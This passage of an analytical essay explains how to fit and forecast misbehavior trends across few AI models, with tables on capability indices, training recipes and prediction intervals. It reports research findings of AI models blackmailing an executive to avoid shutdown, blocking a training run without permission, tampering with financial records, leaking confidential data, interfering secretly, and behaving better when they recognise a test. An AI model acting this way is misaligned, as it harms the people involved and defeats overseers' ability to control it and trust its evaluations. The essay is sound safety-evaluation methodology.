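| Invented rate | Days since the first model | Index points above the first model |
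|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0 | 0 |
| 9% | 126 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 259 | 8.6 |
| 2% | 392 | 17 |

Least squares gives these two lines:

log rate = −1.77 − 1.905 × years

log rate = −1.90 − 0.1207 × index points

The rate falls by about 85% a year on the date axis and by about 11% per point on the index axis. Both lines fit very closely, with R-squared values of 0.988 and 0.995 respectively, but four points are too few for the difference to favor either axis.

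Extending each line to two years after the last model requires no further information on the date axis, but on the index axis the forecaster has to assume how quickly capability will grow. At 15 points a year, the index reaches 17 + 30 = 47 points, so the log rate is −1.90 − 0.1207 × 47 = −7.57, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.05%.

| Growth in capability after the last model | Forecast on the date axis | Forecast on the index axis |
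|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| 7.5 points a year | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 15 points a year | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 30 points a year | 0.05% | 0.0014% |

The two forecasts agree at 15 points a year because the index had been rising at about 16 points a year across the four models. Time and index score were almost interchangeable over that period, so the data can't show which axis is right. If the index rises twice as fast, the forecasts differ by a factor of about 35.

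The pace has changed before. Epoch AI found that frontier models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. In a later analysis, it found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models had gained 6. An analyst fitting an alignment trend in early 2024 would have had to choose an axis just before the choice began to matter.

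In the table, faster progress makes the index forecast more optimistic, which deserves some suspicion. Taken literally, the line implies that speeding up capability research reduces misbehavior. But the invented rate could have fallen because the developer's staff found and fixed faults at a pace set by how quickly people work. In that case, doubling the growth in capability wouldn't change the number of fixes made by the forecast date, and 0.05% would be the better forecast. If more capable models also brought new kinds of faults, both forecasts would be too low. Four points are too few to tell which of these is true, so a careful analyst would report both forecasts and state the assumption behind each.

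A forecaster who uses the index axis but needs an answer for a particular date also has to predict the index. For the next frontier model as of January 1, 2027, Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4 points. On the index line above, the predicted misbehavior rate changes by a factor of about 3.4 across that interval, before counting uncertainty in the line itself.

### Errors in the horizontal position

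Least squares assumes that the horizontal positions are exact. Dates meet this assumption, but index values are estimates. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 at 158.7, with a 90% interval from 156.4 to 161.5. The estimates also change when Epoch adds models or benchmarks and refits the index. GPT-5.2 is 3.8 points above GPT-5 in the worked example, but 3.3 points above it in the data from September 1. Using 3.3 would change the forecast for fast growth only from 0.0014% to 0.0015%, but an analyst should still record which edition of the index a trend uses.

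Random error in the horizontal variable also biases the slope. It spreads the points out sideways without moving them up or down, so the fitted line comes out too flat. If the errors are independent of one another and of the true positions, then on average, and in large samples,

fitted slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true positions and E is the variance of the errors. The bias is small when the models are far apart compared with the errors. In the worked example, with 17 points between the first model and the last, errors like the one for GPT-5.5 would flatten the slope by only about 4%. The models from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 sit much closer together. The variance of their index values is about 8.5, and their published intervals imply an error variance of about 1.7. That leaves 6.8 for the true positions, so the fitted slope would be about a fifth too shallow.

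These figures are only a rough guide, because four points are a small sample and errors in an index aren't independent. For example, a benchmark that happens to suit all the recent models would raise their scores together and stretch the top of the scale.

If misbehavior rises with capability, a slope that is too flat will understate future misbehavior. Such a slope is cautious only when misbehavior is falling, because the forecast will then be too high.

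Time horizons have a similar problem because they depend on noisy estimates of task length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that no one completed under timed conditions, researchers guess the length, and 80% of the guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded task lengths are probably too high on average, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the most capable models. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the estimated horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Correcting for the noise might lower the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. An alignment trend plotted against time horizon is subject to the same error, which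 is largest at the end of the axis nearest the forecast.

### No agreed position for "superhuman"

People who extend an alignment trend often want to project it to superhuman AI, but superhuman AI has no agreed position on any of these axes. Release order and compute have no natural threshold for it, and its date is a forecast that experts dispute.

Capability measures help less than one might hope. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A skilled person can still finish a 17-week task. But METR measures tasks by how long people take, so a task that no person could complete has no length on its scale. Ho and colleagues point out that it would also be hard to say from their own scale which tasks a system could do, even if we knew it was two "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" ahead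 of today's best.

In the worked example, an analyst who places "superhuman" 30 index points above the last model would predict a misbehavior rate of 0.05%, while one who places it 60 points above would predict 0.0014% from the same line. A forecast is clearer if it is given for a stated number of index points and readers are left to decide what such a model could do.

### Whether safety scores follow capability

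A capability axis is useful for forecasting only if behavior changes with capability in some regular way. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested this across a few dozen models. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model and calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A developer's scores on these tests would therefore tend to improve as its models grew more capable, even without additional safety work. The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for presenting that kind of improvement as progress on safety.

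Tests of what models tend to do gave the opposite result, with more capable models generally behaving worse. The correlation with capability was −0.67 for sycophancy and −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measures power-seeking and harm. Plotting the same models against capability could therefore show a hopeful or a worrying trend, depending on which test the analyst chose.

Newer studies of behavior mostly find a weaker connection. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation with a general knowledge score was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across an expanded set of 40, though the interval for the larger set still included −0.44. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability, and *Emergent Misaligned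 Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* reports none between capability rank and misalignment rate across its twelve models. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examines the slightly different question of whether strategic considerations explain more of a model's behavior as capability grows. It found no strong trend when it grouped models by time horizon or used the ECI.

These weak correlations are less conclusive than they look. Wang and colleagues measured capability with tests of factual knowledge, and they acknowledge that error in such a measure can hide a real association. Small samples can also create an association that isn't there. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven they drew from the 18 gave a correlation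 of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Most of this evidence compares models from many developers, so a single developer's series could still follow capability more closely. The Opus models provide little evidence of this. Opus 4.6 gained nearly as much capability over Opus 4.5 as Opus 4.5 had over Opus 4.1, but misaligned behavior in Anthropic's audit fell by a large amount only between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

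Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that capability was responsible. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes of its own results that models with higher ECI scores also tend to differ in release date, architecture, training on human feedback and their companies' approaches to alignment. A line fitted to the index includes the effects of all of these.

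## Separating the effect of scale from changes in training

Developers change the training recipe as they build more capable models, so a line fitted on any of these axes combines the effects of both changes. The two are confounded, which means we can't tell from the data which of them produced the effect.

Two equations make the problem exact. The first describes how a misbehavior rate depends on its causes:

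log rate = a + b × scale + c × recipe + error

Scale could be training compute or a capability index. Recipe is an imaginary score for how much the developer has done to prevent the misbehavior. The coefficient b is the effect of raising scale while the recipe stays fixed, and c is the effect of improving the recipe while scale stays fixed. The second equation describes what developers do. If they improve the recipe by k with every step up in scale, then

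recipe = d + k × scale

Substituting this into the first equation gives

log rate = (a + c × d) + (b + c × k) × scale + error

A line fitted to the log rate against scale therefore has slope b + c × k. Testing more models that follow the same pattern would give a more precise estimate of that sum but would never separate b from c × k.

The sum can hide effects that work in opposite directions. The invented rates of 16%, 9%, 5% and 2% roughly halve with each generation, and all three rows below fit them equally well. The forecasts start from the fitted value for generation 4, about 2.2%.

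| Effect of one generation's extra scale | Effect of one generation's training changes | Rate three releases later, if the recipe keeps improving | Rate three releases later, if the recipe stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the rate | None | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| None | Halve the rate | 0.29% | 2.2% |
| Raises the rate by half | Cut the rate by two-thirds | 0.29% | 7.5% |

In the last row, scale makes misbehavior worse, and the rate keeps falling only because of the developer's repairs. No one could tell this from the four scores.

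A single score for the recipe is also too simple, because each release has its own recipe. With four models, the equation has four observations and five unknowns: a starting level, an effect of scale, and three numbers for how the later recipes differ from the first. An analyst could pick any value for the effect of scale, even a large positive one, and then choose the other four unknowns to reproduce all four rates exactly.

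Outsiders can't measure the training recipe either. In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, third-party data, contractors' work, data from users who opted in, and material it generated itself. It names two kinds of reinforcement learning but doesn't say how much of each it used.

The training recipe can also affect the horizontal axis when an analyst measures scale with benchmarks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates," which have nearly the same content as a test question but different wording. It reports duplicates for 78% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and finds that training on duplicates raises benchmark scores. Two equally able models could therefore score differently on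 a capability index because one had more duplicates in its training data.

### The blackmail tests

The fall in blackmail by Claude models is the best-documented case of a changed training recipe. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from many developers in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could do something harmful to protect itself or reach a goal. Anthropic calls such behavior agentic misalignment. In the best-known scenario, an agent reading an organization's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

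Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in tests of agentic misalignment, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* puts the change one release earlier, saying that agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5. The two accounts barely conflict, because Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate was well under 1%.

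A line through these scores would slope steeply downward on any axis that puts Opus 4 first. The table shows the rates beside details of the training. Most of the rates come from a footnote to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and the training details come from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a longer technical report on the same work.

| Model | Blackmail rate | What is known about the training |
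|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Up to 96% | Safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, without tools |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Well under 1% | Included invented scenarios similar to the test |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0% | Included invented scenarios similar to the test |
| Opus 4.5 | 0% | No such scenarios; new training on principles and character |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | 0% | Same approach as Opus 4.5 |

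Anthropic adds that the newer models' training data may contain information about the test, which could confound their scores. The near-zero scores therefore come from models trained with at least two training recipes, and exposure to this information may have contributed to some of them.

Leike lists three interventions Anthropic used against agentic misalignment: supervised data, which gives the model good responses to imitate; prompts for reinforcement learning, which put the model in situations where training can reward good behavior; and synthetic data for reward modeling, which helps train the system that assigns rewards. He doesn't give a separate effect for each, so his account supports the claim that the combination worked but doesn't show which interventions mattered.

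Kutasov and colleagues come closer to an answer because they varied the training while holding the model fixed. They gave copies of Sonnet 4 different sets of extra training data and measured the average misbehavior rate across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had finished the first stage of Sonnet 4's training before it published the original research, so the model couldn't have been trained on descriptions of these scenarios.

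| Extra training data | Amount, in tokens | Average misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

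Scale can't explain these differences, since every row is the same model. The amount of data doesn't explain them either, since repeating some of the measurements with each dataset cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts gave similar results.

Details of the training recipe that an outsider would never see made a large difference to the misbehavior rate. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The misbehavior rate was 1% with the full process, 2% without the revision of the question (a difference within the margin of error), and 19% without the rewriting of the answer. An analyst who recorded only that a developer had "added ethical advice data" would treat the 1% and 19% versions as the same recipe.

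Other experiments tried to change the model's general expectations about AI. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller, Haiku-class model, versions that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning stayed better aligned throughout it.

These results are strong evidence that changing the training recipe can produce most of a fall like the one in the Claude series. They are much weaker evidence about scale, because Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models and acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. In the first equation, they showed that c is large, but b remains unknown.

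### Training close to the test

A developer can lower a model's score on a misbehavior test by training it on situations that resemble the test, but the model may not improve in other situations. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of 100 kinds of situation, and a test covers one of them. Training that eliminates the misbehavior in that one kind lowers the test score from 20% to zero, but it lowers the average over all 100 kinds only to 19.8%.

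In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test reduced agentic misalignment but didn't improve the results of a broader automated audit. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior. The same difference appeared between released models. Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the similar scenarios, had almost the same blackmail rate as Opus 4.5 but misbehaved far more often in situations unlike its training.

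It is better to check with situations that someone else designed for a different purpose, because setting aside a few scenarios from the same test isn't sufficient. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that training on duplicates of some benchmark questions also improved scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark. The evidence is from capability tests, but it suggests that a model can learn the style of a test along with its particular items.

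*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures outside the original scenarios. In one new scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company and has objected to a training run that it expects to remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. In another, it works on the laptop of a startup founder who is hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, it is at a company that is publishing a misleading safety result. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model.

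| Model | Blocked or altered the training run without permission | Tampered with financial records | Sent confidential information outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The first three models all have a blackmail rate of zero, yet they behave quite differently here, and no column rises or falls steadily. With 20 runs, a count of 8 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%, so most of the changes could be due to chance, but the fall from 13 to 2 is too large for that.

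These results don't show that the improvement in blackmail was an illusion. Opus models told the team when they interfered with the training run, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues were also searching for failures, and they refined the training-run scenario largely against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have inflated those models' rates. Most importantly for a trend, they didn't run Opus 4. The new recipe would look as though it had generalized well if Opus 4 had misbehaved in nearly every run, but its effect would look much narrower if Opus 4 had scored about the same as its successors.

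### Whether the model notices the test

A change in training can also lower a misbehavior rate by making a model better at recognizing tests. Anthropic removed the dataset that was making Opus 4.5 so aware of tests. Leike describes the finished model as "a lot less eval aware and a lot less misaligned" but gives no figures for either change.

If awareness had been hiding much misbehavior, removing it should have raised the measured rate. The rate fell, and Leike's best guess is that awareness has some effect, but a small one compared with the overall progress. This is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if he had said what else changed in training over the same period, because other fixes could have lowered the rate by more than the loss of awareness raised it.

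An experiment on a finished model holds scale and training fixed. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% in the same scenario. The low score therefore depended partly on the model recognizing the test, but 7% is still far below the rates of the worst models in 2025. The 7% figure is a rough estimate of the effect, because the suppression may have been incomplete or may have disturbed the model in other ways.

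Anthropic built Haiku 4.5 for speed and low cost, and it didn't advance the frontier of capability, yet its blackmail rate was zero. Such a low rate in a small model would be the best evidence in the series that changes in training, rather than scale, caused the fall, if the model hadn't speculated so often about being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that this speculation "largely invalidated" the three agentic misalignment scenarios. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results because it didn't trust them to represent what the model would do in a real situation of that kind. In 2026, Anthropic nevertheless counted Haiku 4.5 as the first model in its run of perfect scores. The score may well be an accurate count of blackmail attempts, but it is weak evidence about what lowered the rate.

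### Experiments that separate the causes

Four flagship releases, each with its own scale and training recipe, cover only four of the 16 possible combinations of scale and recipe. Separating the effect of scale from that of the recipe requires results from some of the other 12.

Training one extra model can be enough for a first estimate of the two effects. Suppose the 16% in the invented series came from a small model with an old recipe, and the 9% from a large model with a new one. The developer trains the small model with the new recipe and measures 6%. The new recipe lowered the small model's rate by 10 points, and the extra scale raised the rate by 3 points under the new recipe. If the two effects simply add, a large model with the old recipe should have a rate of 19%. Training that model would test the assumption. A rate of 30% would mean that the new recipe lowers the large model's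 misbehavior rate by 21 points but the small model's by only 10.

Such interactions between model and training seem to be common. In *Alignment Forecasting*, the researchers gave many models further training on many different datasets and recorded whether each of 16 kinds of misbehavior increased. Among the 12 weaker models, the dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 19%, and the kind of misbehavior for 8%. The remaining 40% depended on the particular combination of model and dataset. That share is an upper limit because it includes noise in the labels, and the models differed in family as well as size. Still, an equation that just adds an effect of scale to an effect of the training recipe probably leaves out something important.

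Retraining a flagship model just to fill in a cell would be very expensive, so developers need cheaper comparisons. In an ablation, they remove one ingredient and keep everything else the same, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the steps for producing advice data. They can also take one base model, the product of the first stage of training, and finish it with several recipes. Both methods estimate the effect of training at one scale. To estimate the effect of scale, they can train a size suite, a set of models of several sizes that share one recipe. The results would still have to hold for models larger than any in the experiment.

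Open developers make another comparison possible by publishing both a base model and its post-trained version, which has had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used these pairs to find out how closely models resemble people. They collected transcripts of psychological experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how well each model predicted the participants' individual responses. Across generations of the Qwen family, the base models became more humanlike. Post-training made the models less humanlike, and the gap grew:

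| Generation | Average gap between base and post-trained models, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Testing only the post-trained models would show the net result of two opposing trends. The outcome measured is resemblance to human behavior, including human errors and biases. Binz and colleagues distinguish this from alignment in the safety sense, since a less humanlike model could be safer or more dangerous. The gaps are small by the usual standards in psychology. The comparison separates two stages of training but does not fully separate scale from training recipe, because the base models' data also changed between generations.

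The study also shows that the direction of a recipe's effect depends on the purpose of the training. Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in experiments, was 0.28 standard deviations more humanlike than its starting model on tasks it hadn't seen. The amount of post-training is therefore a poor description of a recipe, even if an analyst could measure it.

Disclosure would help outsiders and cost much less than any experiment. Kutasov and colleagues state that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, so an analyst has reason to treat those two scores separately from the rest. With each release, developers could state which tested behaviors they had trained against and how closely the training resembled the tests, without giving away the data. These disclosures would show where a trend line spans a change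 in training, though they wouldn't fill in the missing cells of the grid.

### Forecasting the combined effect

A forecaster might argue that the two effects don't need to be separated, because the next model's developer will also increase scale and repair faults at the same time. The combined slope, b + c × k, would then be enough for the forecast. Similarly, someone can predict next year's road deaths by extending the recent trend, without knowing how much of it came from better cars rather than better roads.

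In *Alignment Forecasting*, two of the four inputs to the forecasting equation had a correlation of 0.97. The equation gave one of them a negative weight, as if training data that pushed a model harder toward a misbehavior made that misbehavior less likely. The researchers attribute this to the correlation between the inputs. When they dropped that input, the forecasts ranked cases just as well, scoring 0.802 instead of 0.797 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An equation can predict well even when its individual coefficients make no sense, as long as its inputs stay correlated.

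The forecaster therefore has to assume that developers will keep improving the training recipe as quickly, relative to scale, as they did over the fitted models, that these improvements will work as well on more capable models, and that the direct effect of scale won't change. Constant effort isn't enough to guarantee this. A developer could double its safety staff and still see the slope flatten if the remaining faults were harder to find.

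Kutasov and colleagues describe a process that has become standard at Anthropic, in which researchers look for the cause of a fault, test their explanations, develop a fix that works on a separate test, and then apply it to a large training run. A developer with such a process and a commercial interest in reliable models will probably keep fixing the faults it finds, at least over the next release or two.

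The history of the blackmail tests looks more like one large repair after one discovery than steady effort, though. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. Anthropic found the problem and changed its safety training substantially, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero within months. The same test can't show another drop that large because the rate is already so low. Future progress depends on finding other faults, including ones that no current test measures.

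The combined effect may even have changed direction recently. Leike recalls that several early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved in worrying ways: Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were often deceptive. In early 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says aged badly. An analyst who had fitted a line to those models would have predicted more misbehavior as reinforcement learning grew. Developers did scale it up, but they also changed the training recipe, and audit scores were much better by the end of the year. Assuming constant repair would have been too pessimistic in early 2025, and it could be too optimistic if developers reach models whose work they can't check.

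Even a correct forecast of the combined effect doesn't predict what would happen if a developer cut its safety training to release a model sooner, or what a government should expect from a company that copies the scale but skips the repairs. In the invented series, the same four scores fit a result three releases later that could be 0.29% or 7.5%.

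## Calculating how far off a forecast from four points can be

Suppose a forecaster knows how the developer's training recipe will change and that the log of the misbehavior rate falls in a straight line across generations. The forecast can still be wrong, because four points give only an estimate of the line and a new model won't fall exactly on it. A prediction interval shows how large the error is likely to be. It is a range that should contain a new observation with a stated probability, usually 95%, if the assumed statistical model is right.

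On natural-log rates, least squares gives this line for the invented series of 16%, 9%, 5% and 2%:

log rate = −1.08 − 0.683 × generation

R-squared is 0.986, and extending the line gives 1.1% for generation 5 and 0.14% for generation 8.

### The formula and its terms

The standard formula, which appears in Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, is

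estimate ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here n is the number of models, x₀ is the generation to forecast, x̄ is the average generation in the data (2.5), and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances from that average (5).

| Term | What it allows for | Generation 5 | Generation 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| estimate | Nothing; it is the height of the line | −4.49 | −6.54 |
| t | Having to estimate s from very few points | 4.30 | 4.30 |
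| s | The typical distance of a model from the line | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 1 | The new model's own distance from the line | 1 | 1 |
| 1/n | Error in the overall height of the line | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx | Error in the slope, which matters more further from the data | 1.25 | 6.05 |

To get s, the analyst squares the four residuals on the log scale (−0.069, +0.038, +0.133 and −0.101), adds the squares, divides by n − 2, and takes the square root. The result, 0.130, means a typical model misses the line by about 14% of the predicted rate, so a model predicted to score 5% might score 4.4% or 5.7%.

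For generation 8, the three terms under the square root add up to 7.3, and t × s × √7.3 is about 1.52. Adding 1.52 to the logarithm of the rate multiplies the rate by about 4.6, and subtracting it divides the rate by the same factor.

| Generation | Forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.46% to 2.7% |
| 8 | 0.14% | 0.03% to 0.66% |

The interval for generation 5 extends above the 2% that generation 4 scored. If generation 5 scored 2.5%, all five scores would still be compatible with a rate that halves with each generation, although people would probably say the trend had reversed.

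Leaving out the 1 under the square root gives a confidence interval, which covers only the position of the line. For generation 5, it runs from 0.56% to 2.2%. Some software draws this narrower band around a fitted line by default, but it is the wrong interval for predicting an individual model's result. With very many generations, the confidence interval would shrink almost to nothing, but the prediction interval wouldn't, because individual models would still scatter around the line as much as before.

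### Why the multiplier is so large

The usual multiplier for a 95% range, 1.96, applies when the amount of scatter is known, but here the analyst has to estimate it from the residuals. A line can always pass through two points, so fitting one to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information about scatter. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true scatter could be anywhere from about half of the estimated 0.130 to about six times as large, at 95% confidence.

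The t multiplier compensates for this. The multipliers below come from a table by NIST (2015), the US standards agency. The last two columns give the factor by which a forecast could be too high or too low, assuming evenly spaced models and the same scatter of 0.130 in every row.

| Models | Degrees of freedom | 95% t multiplier | Factor for the next model | Factor four models ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
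| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 21 | 480 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.30 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.18 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.78 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.45 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With three models, the forecast interval is too wide to be useful, even though the points lie as close to the line as they do in the other rows. A fourth model narrows the interval greatly, and a fifth narrows it moderately. After that the gains are small, and most of the remaining width comes from the scatter of the points around the line.

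Using 1.96 in place of 4.30 more than halves the width of the interval on the log scale. For generation 8, the interval would run from 0.07% to 0.29%. But with two degrees of freedom, an interval built with 1.96 contains the new score only about 81% of the time, rather than the intended 95%.

### When each model inherits from the last

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, so one model landing below the line doesn't affect where its successor lands. This assumption describes luck in testing well but model development less well, because developers build each model with much of the data, code and methods of the previous one. If a cleaner dataset pushed generation 4 below the line, generation 5 will probably use that dataset too and start from the lower level.

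A random walk with drift describes this kind of inheritance. The log rate of each model equals the log rate of the one before, plus a fixed average change (the drift), plus a new random shock. No later model returns to an underlying line, so the shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this model to forecast the costs of technologies such as solar panels and transistors. For a forecast τ steps past the last observation, from m observed steps, they derive

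forecast variance = s² × (τ + τ²/m)

where s is now the standard deviation of the steps. The first term comes from the shocks that will accumulate before the forecast date, and the second from error in the estimated drift. The t multiplier has m − 1 degrees of freedom.

Four models give only three steps. In the invented series they are −0.575, −0.588 and −0.916 on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.193. The average step is exactly a halving, because the rate fell eightfold, from 16% to 2%, in three steps. Halving 2% four more times gives a forecast of 0.125% for generation 8. The term in brackets is 4 + 16/3, or 9.33, and the forecast could be off by a factor of nearly 13 either way.

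| | Independent errors around a line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 5 | 1.1% (0.46% to 2.7%) | 1.0% (0.38% to 2.6%) |
| Generation 8 | 0.14% (0.03% to 0.66%) | 0.125% (0.01% to 1.6%) |

The two methods give very similar forecasts for the next model. Four models ahead, the random walk forecast ranges from almost no improvement over generation 4 to a 200-fold improvement.

The random walk is also more sensitive than the regression line to the latest score. Its drift estimate depends only on the first and last models' scores, and the two in between affect only the width of the interval. If generation 4 had scored 1% instead of 2%, the random-walk forecast for generation 8 would be five times lower, while the regression forecast would be 3.7 times lower. This makes the random walk riskier when the latest model may have scored high by luck.

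Four points can't show which description is right. Farmer and Lafond's series were often 15 or 20 points long, and they considered most of them much too short for the usual tests of whether shocks persist. They had to pool data on 53 technologies, whose costs on average followed the random walk better. *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield's 1998 guide for forecasters, describes two models that fitted one series about equally well. The model with lasting shocks gave much wider intervals than the one without, and Chatfield judged the wider intervals more realistic.

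Misbehavior rates probably contain both kinds of error, because developers carry real changes in one model over to the next, and each test also adds its own random error. I would report the wider interval for any forecast more than one or two generations ahead.

Another sign that four models are too few is that the average squared forecast error, measured relative to the estimated scatter, is infinite. Farmer and Lafond's formula for this average has m − 3 in its denominator, which is zero with three steps. A 95% interval still exists, but the misses outside it can be so large that the average squared error does not converge. In most of their own tests they used five steps at a time, which they call "admittedly very small."

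### Whether the order could be luck

Claiming only that the rate has fallen, and not by chance, is more modest than forecasting it. Four different rates can come in 24 orders, all equally likely if the rate is unrelated to the generation number. One order falls at every step and one rises at every step, so the chance of getting either is 2/24, or 0.083.

This is an exact rank test, and 0.083 is its two-sided p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there is no trend. With four models, the p-value on this test can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however steep the fall. With five models in perfect order, it is 2/120, or 0.017.

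The usual test of the regression line's slope seems to do far better with the same four scores, giving a p-value of about 0.007. The extra confidence comes from assuming that the errors are normally distributed around a straight line on the log scale, which four points are too few to check.

An analyst could lower the rank test's p-value to 0.042 by testing only for a fall. That is legitimate if the analyst decided before seeing any scores that a rise would be of no interest, but few people studying misbehavior could say so. A more common problem is choosing a behavior after looking at the results. If an audit scored 36 behaviors and none had a real trend, about three would, on average, rise or fall steadily across four models by chance.

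The rank test has its own assumption, that every order is equally likely when there is no trend. If rates follow a random walk with no drift, long runs in one direction are much more common. Each step is then equally likely to go up or down, so the three steps between four points all go the same way a quarter of the time.

| Models in perfect order | p-value if every order is equally likely | p-value if every step is a coin toss |
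|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.031 |

When models inherit from one another, it takes seven of them in a row to get below 0.05. This test ignores the size of the steps, so a series of very large falls is better evidence than the last column suggests. But the 0.25 is worth remembering when considering whether three successive improvements could be luck.

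### Many test items and few models

Most error bars published with test scores do not depend on the number of models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger set, and recommends reporting a standard error with each score to show how much the score would vary with a different draw. The standard error has to account for questions that come in related groups. On two popular tests, this adjustment made it larger, in some cases by a factor of three or more.

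Calculating a standard error over questions is an improvement on publishing bare scores. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, reanalyzes a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant. But a standard error over questions is little help in estimating how far the next generation might land from the trend.

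*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) is a good example because it has 82,256 ratings but very few model generations. Twenty-six professional red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 harmful prompts, half using only text and half combining text with an image. The researchers gave all the prompts to four models and later to a newer model from each family. Human raters, who didn't know which model they were judging, scored the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5.

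The attack success rate is the share of attacks that got harmful content out of a model.

| Family | Older model | Newer model | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 19% | GPT-5, 27% | +8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19% | +10 |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B, 62% | Pixtral Large, 55% | −7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus, 39% | Qwen Omni, 34% | −5 |

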